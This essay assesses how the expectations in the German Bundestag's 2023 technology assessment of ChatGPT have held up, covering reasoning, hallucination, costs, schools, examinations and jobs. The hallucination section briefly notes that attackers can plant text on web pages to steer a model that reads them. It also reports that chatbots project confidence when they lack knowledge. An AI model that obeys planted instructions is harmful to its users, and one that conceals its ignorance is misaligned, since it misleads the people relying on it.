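# The German Bundestag's 2023 technology assessment of ChatGPT and how its expectations have fared

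## How the paper was made and what it said about the technology

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) advises Germany's federal parliament on the consequences of new science and technology. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run it since 1990. Technology assessment is research into the likely benefits, risks and side effects of a technology, done to inform political decisions. In early 2023 TAB applied it to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released to the public on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Steffen Albrecht, 2023) explained to members of parliament how ChatGPT and similar systems work, what they can and cannot do, and what might follow from their use in companies, health care, the media, public offices, schools and research. The paper, TAB's Background Paper No. 26, exists only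 in German.

### Commission and method

The Bundestag's Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment commissioned the study on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). It asked for a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training, and TAB had two months to do the work. The committee published the study on 21 April, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024), and discussed it at a public hearing on 26 April. The hearing's agenda, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023), lists Albrecht and Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, among the invited experts. In its annual report for 2023, TAB cites the study as one reason it now offers parliament short studies on urgent topics alongside its full-length ones.

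TAB normally commissions reports from outside experts, but this time it had to work too quickly to do so. Albrecht relied mainly on a literature search, two online workshops with other technology assessors (one with colleagues in Karlsruhe, one with the network of European parliamentary offices like TAB) and visits to several public events about ChatGPT. Research on ChatGPT had hardly begun outside technical questions, so he drew more than usual on social networks and online media. He says he aimed to gather a lot of knowledge and experience quickly and to collect critical questions, more than to present settled evidence. He included information up to 24 March 2023 and later items only in exceptional cases. Because time was short, he also offered few policy options and tried instead to work out which questions parliament should keep asking.

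The paper cites newspaper columns and blog posts alongside peer-reviewed studies. Its commission centred on the free standard version of ChatGPT. The stronger successor, GPT-4, came out on 14 March 2023, ten days before the cut-off, and Albrecht could cover it only briefly.

### How firmly the paper speaks

Albrecht commits himself to some of his statements about the future more than to others. Some are his own expectations, stated in his own voice with or without a citation, for example that users should expect costs to rise. Others are reported views, which are hopes or fears he passes on without adopting, such as the fear of a dramatic increase in spam. A third kind is the conditional expectation, in which he claims that something will happen only if a named condition holds. Later events can test these expectations only where the condition was met.

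The sorting is hard to do cleanly because the paper is full of impersonal phrases common in German official writing, such as "it is feared that", which don't specify who holds the fear. The verbs help a little. Albrecht uses "dürfte" (roughly "will probably") for what he himself considers likely and "könnte" ("could") for what is only possible.

Much of the technical part describes how ChatGPT behaved in its first four months and makes no forecast. Albrecht calls this a snapshot and warns that the situation could change quickly and thoroughly. Yet in his summary he also attributes the limits of language models to the system or its architecture, which is a much stronger claim. Readers therefore have to ask whether each weakness belonged to the ChatGPT of March 2023 or to language models in general. The distinction matters because Albrecht derives from these limits a general rule that responsible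 use is confined to areas where users can judge the quality of the results or where factual accuracy matters less.

### How a language model works

A language model is a computer model trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Albrecht describes it as a network of simple mathematical functions arranged in layers, where the results of one layer feed into the next. Weighting factors, called parameters, determine how strongly each result counts, and training adjusts them. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, passes them through all the layers and produces a single word or part of a word. It repeats this process until the answer is complete.

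A team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Earlier networks worked through a text in sequence, whereas a transformer takes in a whole sentence or paragraph at once and can register connections between words that are far apart. It also suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, and this made very large models practical. Albrecht's summary gives ChatGPT's model 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. As his main text makes clear, these are the figures for GPT-3, from 2020, and ChatGPT runs on a further developed family of models called GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-4.

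ChatGPT was trained in two stages. In the first, the model learned to continue text by training on web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia, with nothing later than September 2021. OpenAI treated all these sources as equally reliable. In the second, people wrote model answers and ranked the system's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, which it then used to train the original model. One of ChatGPT's developers credited the conversational data with a large part of its success.

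Albrecht reports that experts disagreed about what this process produces. Some held that such a model strings words together by statistical pattern, without reference to their meaning, like a "stochastic parrot". Others saw a real ability to interpret tasks, which they attributed to the models' size, and expected larger models to gain more abilities.

### Logic and arithmetic

Albrecht saw obvious weaknesses in ChatGPT's logic and mathematics, as he did in its handling of facts. He thought arithmetic errors were to be expected from a system that had learned mainly from text. In the studies he cites, ChatGPT miscalculated, especially with large numbers, and made mistakes on logic puzzles. When asked whether 10 kg of iron or 10 kg of feathers weighs more, it chose the iron. It consistently presented its wrong answers as plausible and correct.

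Albrecht turned for an explanation to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-authors, who held that language models cannot form abstractions, such as general laws about the things their texts describe. He then made an almost equally strong claim in his own voice, writing that the systems cannot develop an understanding, in the human sense, of what they answer and whether it is right. A footnote adds that OpenAI had already hurried out an update to improve ChatGPT's mathematics, but Albrecht could not check whether it had helped.

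This was an accurate description of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it has not held as a limit of language models. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems on which the best model had managed about 5 per cent in July 2025. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI. People can still argue about whether a machine that does such work understands it "in the human sense", and no test score will settle that, but the practical conclusion that language models are unfit for logical and mathematical tasks is wrong today.

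Newer models still sometimes fail easy questions like the one about the iron and the feathers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Nearly three quarters of the errors came from visual perception, a weakness that could not show up in a text-only chatbot. Albrecht's point now holds only as a problem of consistency, which is smaller than an inability to reason but may not feel much smaller to a user who cannot check the answer.

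### Hallucination

A hallucination is output from a language model that sounds plausible but is false or invented. Albrecht also offers the word "Fabulieren" (making things up), because some critics dislike the medical overtones of "hallucination". He gives several reasons why it happens. Developers had tuned ChatGPT to answer whether or not it had a good answer. Training also severs the connection between a statement and its source, so references may be invented too. In a 2022 study by Lin and colleagues, models that had gone through only the first stage of training gave factual answers less often the more parameters they had.

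He then reports the biologist Carl Bergstrom's opinion that hallucination results from design decisions. In his view, ChatGPT lacks a model of knowledge, so it replies with inventions that sound plausible. More time or effort in development would not fix this; at most, new approaches in AI research might. Tina Klüwer, who spoke at the hearing for an AI start-up centre and the German AI industry association, wanted more use of the technology. But she also told the committee, in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (Klüwer 2023), that errors were unavoidable with such masses of data and that eliminating them completely was hardly conceivable.

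Albrecht himself was more open to the possibility of fixes and listed several that researchers were already discussing. Developers could add formally structured knowledge to the training data, let the model consult a database or a body of texts while it answers, or have people judge its answers for truth. He also warned that when a model consults public web pages, an attacker can plant text there that steers its behaviour.

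*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gave a different diagnosis. It argued that some errors follow from the statistics of the first training stage, because a fact that appears only once or twice in the data, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern that a model could learn. It also argued that the errors persist because the usual tests reward guessing. These tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets a higher score. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one almost never declined to answer, and was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. The newer one declined about half the questions, and was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent.

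This counts partly against Bergstrom, since a change in how developers score answers is not the new kind of AI research he thought necessary. But it supports his other claim, that design choices cause the problem. It also fits an objection Albrecht mentions briefly, that the systems give no sign of when they lack knowledge and so deceive users about their ability. Klüwer's forecast is the safest. A model can avoid a false answer by declining to give one, but people would then have to accept a chatbot that declines every second question. Results from two small models on one test are also weak evidence of how often the strongest systems invent things in ordinary use.

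### Larger models

Albrecht wrote that language models had improved since early tests of GPT-3, but that their remaining weaknesses made it seem questionable to enlarge them up to technical or financial limits, and that the expected progress did not justify the considerable resources used. He cited Emily Bender and her co-authors, who had coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", in support. In his chapter on sustainability, he also reported the view that models would soon reach the limits of available computing power and energy if they kept growing exponentially. He used an estimate that training GPT-3 had taken 1,287 megawatt hours of electricity, about the yearly demand of 400 average German households.

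"Larger" can mean two things here, and his own table of models keeps them apart better than his argument does. The work of training depends on the number of parameters and on the amount of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two and then multiplies by six:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind presented in 2022, has only 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. That makes about 6 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice as many as for GPT-3. Developers had begun to put their computing power into more text instead of more parameters before Albrecht wrote, so a curve of rising parameter counts was already a poor guide to later development.

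Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

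Albrecht was wrong about the yield, because progress since 2023 has been far greater than "questionable" suggests. He was closer to the truth in doubting that size alone would bring progress, but he deserves only limited credit for this. The threshold Kaplan names is about 300 times the computation that went into GPT-3, so a model can stay below it and still be enormous by the standards of 2023. The reported limit may exist, but it did not stop progress over the next three and a half years, partly because developers learned to get more out of each operation.

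### Three trends

Albrecht declined to predict where the research would go, since ChatGPT's abilities had surprised even experts. He named three trends that were already visible.

Multimodality was one of them, meaning that models would handle images and sound as well as text. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 explaining the joke in a picture and turning a sketch into the code for a website, and Google had connected a language model to the sensors of a robot. Albrecht imagined uses in medical imaging, but also misuse to produce deepfakes. Multimodal models are now common, although the errors that Kelly and colleagues counted suggest that models are still worst at interpreting images.

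He also expected much from linking language models to other systems, above all as a way round their weakness in logic, arithmetic and facts. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. One let it pass a question to the calculating search engine Wolfram Alpha and put the result into words. Another, from the automation service Zapier, let it send an e-mail as well as write it. The Zapier example came closer to how language models are now used. They work as agents that operate other programs on their own over many steps, and companies give them whole pieces of work to do this way. Albrecht saw the links chiefly as a way to fix the models' weaknesses and as a convenient interface. He wrote little about what happens when a system acts for hours without a person checking what it does.

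The remaining trend was toward smaller, leaner models. Someone had got a version of Meta's LLaMA model to run on a Raspberry Pi, a minimal computer for hobbyists, with some loss of performance. Maslej and colleagues (2025) report in Stanford University's *AI Index Report* that the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Large models also improved over this period, but the reduction in size is directly relevant to Albrecht's financial expectations.

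### What it costs

The clearest conditional expectation in the paper concerns search engines with a built-in chatbot. Albrecht expected operators to offer the chat function only for some kinds of query or only to some customers, unless technical innovation lowered running costs. He reasoned that training a model is expensive, but the operator pays for it only once. Each answer costs little, but a search engine gives a vast number of them, and by the estimate he cites, a chatbot's answer cost up to ten times as much as an ordinary search. Operators' profits would therefore probably shrink.

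The innovation came, and prices fell sharply. According to the same *AI Index Report*, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost 20 dollars in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. Prices are not the same as the provider's costs, and a search company may well use a stronger model than GPT-3.5, but a fall of that size far exceeds a factor of ten. Google has shown AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results since May 2024, free of charge, though not for every query. A company can have reasons other than cost for leaving a summary out, such as a question on which a wrong answer would do harm, so the missing summaries do not confirm Albrecht's expectation about rationing. Because he had made an exception for the fall in costs that then occurred, his expectation was never tested.

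Albrecht also expected, without any condition, that using such systems would become more expensive. In a passage on inequality in his summary, he wrote that skills were already unevenly distributed and that financial costs would add to the gap. The chapter he cites there describes how OpenAI combined a free basic version with a paid subscription, and it reports doubts about how the huge investments would ever pay off. It contains no estimate of future prices, so he seems to have inferred the increase from the losses that such companies would have to recover.

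The expectation was wrong about the cost of a given quality of answer, as the collapse in token prices shows, but it was more accurate about access to the best available system. OpenAI charged 20 dollars a month for its subscription in early 2023, and in December 2024 it added one at 200 dollars for heavy users. The strongest models also write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses many more tokens, so a task can become more expensive even as the price per token falls. Anyone content with the ChatGPT of 2023 can now get a system as good for almost nothing. The inequality that worried Albrecht is now between people who use a system of that quality and those who can pay for the newest model.

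### Two views of the pace

The committee also had a quite different forecast from Rasmus Rothe, who represented the AI industry association and the investment firm Merantix. In *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, he called the chatbot's release a turning point that would precede exponential improvements, and told members to expect rapid and far-reaching progress, including in images and video. He gave four reasons, none of which concerned how language models work: ChatGPT put pressure on OpenAI's competitors to build more models, showed companies and consumers what they could do with them, drew students into the field, and attracted investors.

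Rothe was right about the speed of progress, and Albrecht was too cautious. Albrecht based his expectations on what the system's design allowed in early 2023, while Rothe considered who would now want to improve it and how strongly. Rothe's approach turned out to be the better guide to the following three years, but his forecast was also much easier to make. He gave no dates or measures and did not say which of the known weaknesses would disappear. He also had an interest in being optimistic, since he went on to ask parliament for restraint in regulation in the short term.

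A year later, Albrecht (2024), in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, largely repeated the paper's view that the models do not understand texts, have no relation to the world the texts describe, and invent content and sources. He softened the claim that they cannot form abstractions, writing instead that they have "difficulties" with abstraction and logical problems. He also recorded that newer chatbots handled speech and images, and that some accepted inputs of up to 75,000 words, compared with about 3,000 for the first ChatGPT. He still judged that development since the release had been evolutionary, within the possibilities and limits of the existing systems. That judgement was defensible in October 2023, when he last consulted his online sources.

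## Schools and universities

The committee's special focus was education, but Albrecht was surprised at how much attention ChatGPT was getting in that field. He thought its made-up information and hidden biases were good reasons not to rush it into such a sensitive area. Training events for teachers were nevertheless drawing record numbers. He treated secondary schools and universities together, and left out primary schools because only a few interested teachers were discussing ChatGPT there.

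The interest lasted. According to a statement submitted to the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, 74 per cent of young people in Germany use AI. In a 2025 survey cited in the same statement, 82 per cent of the state's teachers were familiar with AI and 63 per cent used it in class. An association of mainly grammar-school teachers published that survey, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of school.

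### Learning

Albrecht reported the fear that pupils and students would rely on ChatGPT so heavily that they failed to build skills of their own, such as writing well or finding and judging information. He doubted this would happen. He argued that teachers are there to motivate learners, whether by examinations or the experience of success, and can supervise work done in class. He also thought one could usually assume that learners were motivated and saw why each step was necessary. He had little evidence either way. The pupils quoted in a press report, which he called anecdotal, included one who asked ChatGPT to explain difficult material and one who copied its answers to English homework when feeling lazy or short of time.

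Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the question in an experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they worked in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without help. During practice, the ordinary version raised grades by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

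The 17 per cent loss is less drastic than it sounds, because pupils' scores varied widely anyway. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit that measures how widely scores spread around the average. A loss of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the field to roughly the 42nd percentile, which is still a lot for four sessions.

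The pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. This is a problem for Albrecht's argument, because a pupil can be motivated and see the need to learn, yet not notice that she isn't learning.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards and another a week later. The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher on the second. The first gain is probably slightly overstated, because more students in the AI group broke the test rules.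 The researchers estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. The second gain is statistically less certain.

The fixed time probably explains much of the difference from homework. Both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent more of that time reading and searching. A pupil doing homework can stop once an answer is on the page. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary pupils, in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as pupils without AI did just as well in the exam.

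*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and finds that learners spent less time on mathematics problems and gained less knowledge from them. Learners were not assigned to use AI, so the researchers inferred its effect by comparing problems that were easier to hand to a chatbot with ones that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it covers ordinary use over almost three years.

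Most randomised trials have found either a gain or no clear effect. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier trials, all of which tested students without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Several trials took place at German universities. Fischer and colleagues gave students in Berlin a tutor based on GPT-4 while they read extracts from an economics textbook, and their exam results rose by 0.34 standard deviations. When students had to read alone for the first ten minutes, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues had students do a programming exercise with ChatGPT, with a purpose-built AI tutor or without AI. Both kinds of AI helped with the exercise, but neither group knew more afterwards than the students who had worked alone.

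The evidence is less favourable for programming as a whole. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies and finds an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with modest harm as well as a large benefit. Some of these studies also let students use the AI during the test, so their results don't measure what the students had learned.

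Better models may not change learning outcomes much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because teaching tasks rarely needed more than the older version could do. Albrecht's question about learning therefore remains much more relevant than his account of what the models could not do.

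How learners use the AI seems to matter more. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to class 61 per cent of the AI users as working with ChatGPT, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent as having it do the work for them. The rest mostly did both. They also reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using AI to aid their own thinking. In four of these, those learners did better on later tests.

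AI tutoring can also work under close human supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the learning platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted and approved 76.4 per cent, changing at most a character or two. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

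Albrecht was right to doubt that there would be a general loss of skills, since the average trial shows a modest gain. But he trusted learners' motivation too much. The Turkish pupils practised in their regular classes and still relied on the chatbot to do the work for them. The restrictions built into the tutoring version protected them, and supervision, which Albrecht mentioned only briefly, appears to have a similar effect.

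### Examinations

Examiners read a student's text as evidence of knowledge and thinking that they cannot observe directly. Albrecht saw that ChatGPT made this evidence doubtful, above all at universities, where teachers know their students less well. He expected that a ban could hardly be enforced, because examiners could prove that a student had used ChatGPT only in some circumstances. But he thought that simply handing the work to ChatGPT would probably be a poor strategy, because its texts contained factual errors and a student who could not spot them risked a bad mark.

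He had some evidence for this. ChatGPT had failed the Bavarian Abitur, the school-leaving examination that qualifies pupils for university. A bachelor's thesis written almost entirely with ChatGPT as a trial had also failed because of "serious deficiencies". But the argument was already weak in 2023, since he also cited studies in which language models had passed standardised examinations in medicine, law and computer science.

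The argument that cheating with a chatbot lowers a student's grade, even if the examiner does not detect it, depended entirely on the chatbot writing worse than the student. Once the chatbot writes better, students can gain by cheating, and the weakest have the most to gain. The Abitur result is no guide to the performance of models that now solve research-level mathematics. Invented references can still expose a student, but that is a much smaller deterrent than a failed exam.

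In the experiment at Middlebury College, graders rated the essays of students who had ChatGPT do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, that advantage was gone. Judging by the published percentages, this group had only about seven people, but the larger group who used ChatGPT both to explain and to write also had an advantage of 0.89 standard deviations in the first essay. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones.

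Albrecht wrote that no software could yet recognise AI-written text reliably, and that researchers expected a race between programs that generate text and programs that detect it. Bavaria's centre for remote examinations advised against using such detectors on students' work, partly because nobody could check how they reached their results, which therefore would not stand up legally. In the 2023 Helmholtz interview *What ChatGPT means for education and science*, Albrecht said he highly doubted that detection would become possible in the foreseeable future, because ChatGPT writes a new text each time. He thought watermarks were more promising. These are patterns in a text that machines can recognise but readers do not notice, and they work only if the developers build them in.

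Detectors have improved more than he expected. Contractor and Reyes ran the essays through Pangram, a current detector. It classed 86 per cent of the text as AI-generated where students had ChatGPT do the work, 21 per cent where they had mainly asked it for explanations, and 57 per cent where they had mixed the two. It also flagged 6.6 per cent of the text by students who were not allowed to use AI. Some of these students may have broken the rules, some may write in a similar style, and some flags may be errors.

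A university could use an AI detector to see how common AI use is in a course, but using one to accuse an individual student is riskier. If a detector wrongly flagged only one honest essay in a hundred, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would still suspect 100 innocent students.

In November 2023, the Munich Administrative Court refused interim relief to an applicant whom the Technical University of Munich had excluded from the selection for a master's course because it judged that AI had written the required essay. The court accepted prima facie evidence and did not require proof from software. The university could therefore rely on what the text itself suggested to experienced examiners, unless the applicant offered a convincing alternative explanation. This shows that a ban can be enforced in some cases, which is compatible with Albrecht's cautious wording. The ruling leaves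 open how a student who does write that well can prove it.

Albrecht was more interested in changing the examinations. His options included allowing ChatGPT openly, having students document how they worked, and adding an oral part. In the Helmholtz interview, he suggested that teachers discuss the question, sources and argument with students along the way and mark those steps too. He thought a chatbot could give very little help with sources, which is no longer true of systems that search the web. Changing how schools examine students was also one of the main themes of the state education ministers' October 2024 recommendations on AI. Supervised and oral examinations take more of teachers' time, however, and Albrecht did not estimate how much.

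### Marking

Albrecht thought machines could not yet mark essays, and he noted that examination regulations usually require a human examiner. He therefore found it far-fetched that learners would submit machine-written texts for other machines to mark.

The technical reason has weakened. Universität Potsdam (2026) reports from a school project that an AI system's marks for the first 50 argumentative essays largely agreed with those of teachers. The result is preliminary, and the sample is too small to show how the system would treat an unusual essay. A pupil whose argument is original but oddly organised especially needs a reader who can recognise its originality. Still, "not yet possible" is too strong for a system whose marks come this close to teachers' on ordinary work.

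The legal reason does not depend on how well a machine marks, so better models will not remove it. However, it applies mainly to formal examinations. With everyday homework, only their own judgement stops pupils and teachers from creating the loop that Albrecht thought far-fetched.

### Inequality

Albrecht wrote that ChatGPT could either widen or narrow the gaps between pupils. Earlier digital tools had often widened them, because strong pupils benefited more and because the tools' spread raised the standard that everyone had to meet. But ChatGPT might help pupils who get little support at home. He judged that the first observations from classrooms pointed to wider gaps, and he worried that fees would widen them further. In the Helmholtz interview, he said teachers were reporting that weaker pupils benefited less from ChatGPT, as studies had found for other learning apps.

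*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) suggests another way gaps could widen. Students learning to write mathematical proofs got access to two AI tools, some earlier than others. Those with earlier access got better homework marks but did not do significantly better in the next exam, which they took without AI. Later, when students could choose, those with less confidence in their own ability used the tools more, and heavier use of the open-ended chatbot was associated with lower exam scores. The chatbot may not have caused the lower scores, since students may turn to it because they are already struggling. But if it did, it would harm the students most drawn to it.

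In the Middlebury experiment, AI mostly moved students in the middle of the range up and left the top and bottom largely unchanged, which fits neither of Albrecht's possibilities well.

The hopeful results come from structured programmes. Google's LearnLM team tested an AI learning tool in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Classes that used it in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations more than classes taught as usual. De Simone and colleagues found a similar gain, 0.24, among secondary pupils in Nigeria who practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. These trials show that AI can help where schools have little money, but an average gain does not show whether weaker pupils caught up with their stronger classmates.

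*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, attributes its good results to a design that withheld answers and made students reflect on how they worked. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Tutoren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament written with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, similarly concludes that AI tutors could give targeted support to pupils from poorer or less educated families, provided the teaching concept, infrastructure and data protection are right.

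None of these studies compares German pupils from richer and poorer homes over several years, so they cannot confirm or refute Albrecht's early signs. They do suggest that fees, which concerned him, matter less than how pupils use the tool. A free chatbot that gives pupils the answers could harm them more than lacking access to one their family cannot afford.

### Data protection and school chatbots

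Albrecht adopted the view that data protection law barred schools and universities from using ChatGPT in teaching in the form OpenAI offered it. OpenAI collected users' data but left largely unclear what it did with them, and anyone under 18 needed a parent's consent. Italy had temporarily blocked the service at the end of March 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages well enough.

German schools had found two ways around the data protection problem. Some used a teacher's own account or invented user details, and had to make sure that nobody typed personal information into the chat. Others used an intermediary that processed the data lawfully and did not pass it on to OpenAI. Albrecht noted that the legal status of these practices was still unclear. He also suggested that schools could run a language model on their own computers, if they could afford it.

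Schools now normally use language models through an intermediary. The German states have jointly developed telli, a chatbot that lets pupils use language models without a personal account with the companies that make them. Private suppliers have also responded to the demand, and bildungsklick's *Neuer Trendmonitor KI in der Bildung erschienen* reports that the range of AI tools for schools from German-speaking countries grew strongly within a year. Albrecht was right that ordinary ChatGPT accounts were unsuitable, but the obstacle was OpenAI's terms and data handling, which public authorities could avoid by buying or building a different service.

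Legal certainty has been slower to develop. In *KI als Chance für gute Bildung* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA was still asking the federal and state governments for a clear and reliable framework. Employers want schools to use more AI, so they have a reason to stress the obstacles, but Albrecht had identified the same gap three years earlier.

### TAB's longer study

TAB had started to examine AI in education well before ChatGPT. In May 2021 it advertised for experts for a monitoring project (*Anwendungspotenziale und Herausforderungen von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bildung*, 2021). One commissioned report reviewed the international research, and another reviewed the situation in Germany. According to TAB's *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education*, the project concentrates on vocational education and training, which Albrecht had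 found underrepresented in the debate about ChatGPT.

TAB supplemented the commissioned reports with newer research and planned to submit the final report to the responsible members of parliament for approval in the third quarter of 2025, more than four years after the call for experts. The delay is understandable because the field changed completely halfway through the project. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, a research synthesis written under a federal programme, faced the same difficulty. It keeps to the broad lines of the debate and treats individual findings as highly provisional.

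## Jobs and working conditions

Albrecht discussed jobs in a scenario about office software. Microsoft and Google had just announced AI assistants that would take minutes, pass tasks to staff and keep project teams informed. He expected such systems to change work, deeply in some sectors, but not to displace it. Displacement here means that employers dismiss people, or don't hire them, because a machine does the work.

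### From tasks to jobs

Until then, highly qualified people had less reason than others to fear automation. Language models could change that for programmers, analysts, lawyers, journalists and creative workers. But Albrecht noted that AI systems such as IBM's Watson had disappointed companies before. Companies would become more productive, but they would also have to buy or develop the systems, run them and train their staff. New kinds of work would arise, and many tasks would still need people. Software developers, for example, also prepare code for reuse and check its quality, and journalists do research, check facts and put events in context.

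Albrecht states his conclusion impersonally ("is expected"), but he presents it as following from his own argument ("therefore"), so it counts as his expectation. One of the three authors he cites for it is the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who has since found some of the main evidence against it. Albrecht adds that ethical and regulatory criteria for developing and using AI will determine which workers lose out and how much.

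Albrecht's argument is weakest where it moves from tasks to jobs. If ten programmers spend half their time coding and AI takes over the coding, five people could do the remaining work. The company will keep all ten only if cheaper software brings in many more orders or if enough new work arises. Albrecht expected new work but gave no reason to think there would be enough of it.

The cost of AI has also been less of an obstacle than he thought. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), of the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), report in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that one in four German firms now uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026), 90 per cent of these firms use generally available models, and only 6 per cent have developed their own. Only 45 per cent had spent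 any money on generative AI in the previous financial year. A lack of training may still slow adoption, since only about half of the firms using AI offer training or plan to.

### Three places to look for displacement

Studies of AI's effect on jobs can reach different results depending on whether they measure dismissals, hiring or the tasks people do. Suppose ten people leave a company of 100 in a year, and it replaces only five because AI does part of the work. A study of layoffs would find no effect because the company dismissed nobody, but there are five fewer jobs. The people who miss out are likely to be young, because young people are the ones looking for a first job. If the remaining 95 employees now spend their mornings checking drafts written by AI, a study of tasks would find a large change that a headcount would not show.

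Albrecht did not say which of these he meant. Changes in workers' tasks would support his expectation, while many dismissals or many fewer hires would contradict it.

### Young workers in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

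Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap follows from comparing the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

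The difference came from hiring rather than dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs for any reason, and this was at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and colleagues that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. A study by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, summarised in TH Deggendorf's *KI und der Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. But statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so such figures can leave out people who have never had one.

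Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second. This fits Albrecht's remark that the outcome would depend on how companies use the systems.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

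US interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies slowed their hiring after the pandemic. Either could have reduced openings for young people. To check whether they did, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them. The table gives the resulting gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds.

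| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

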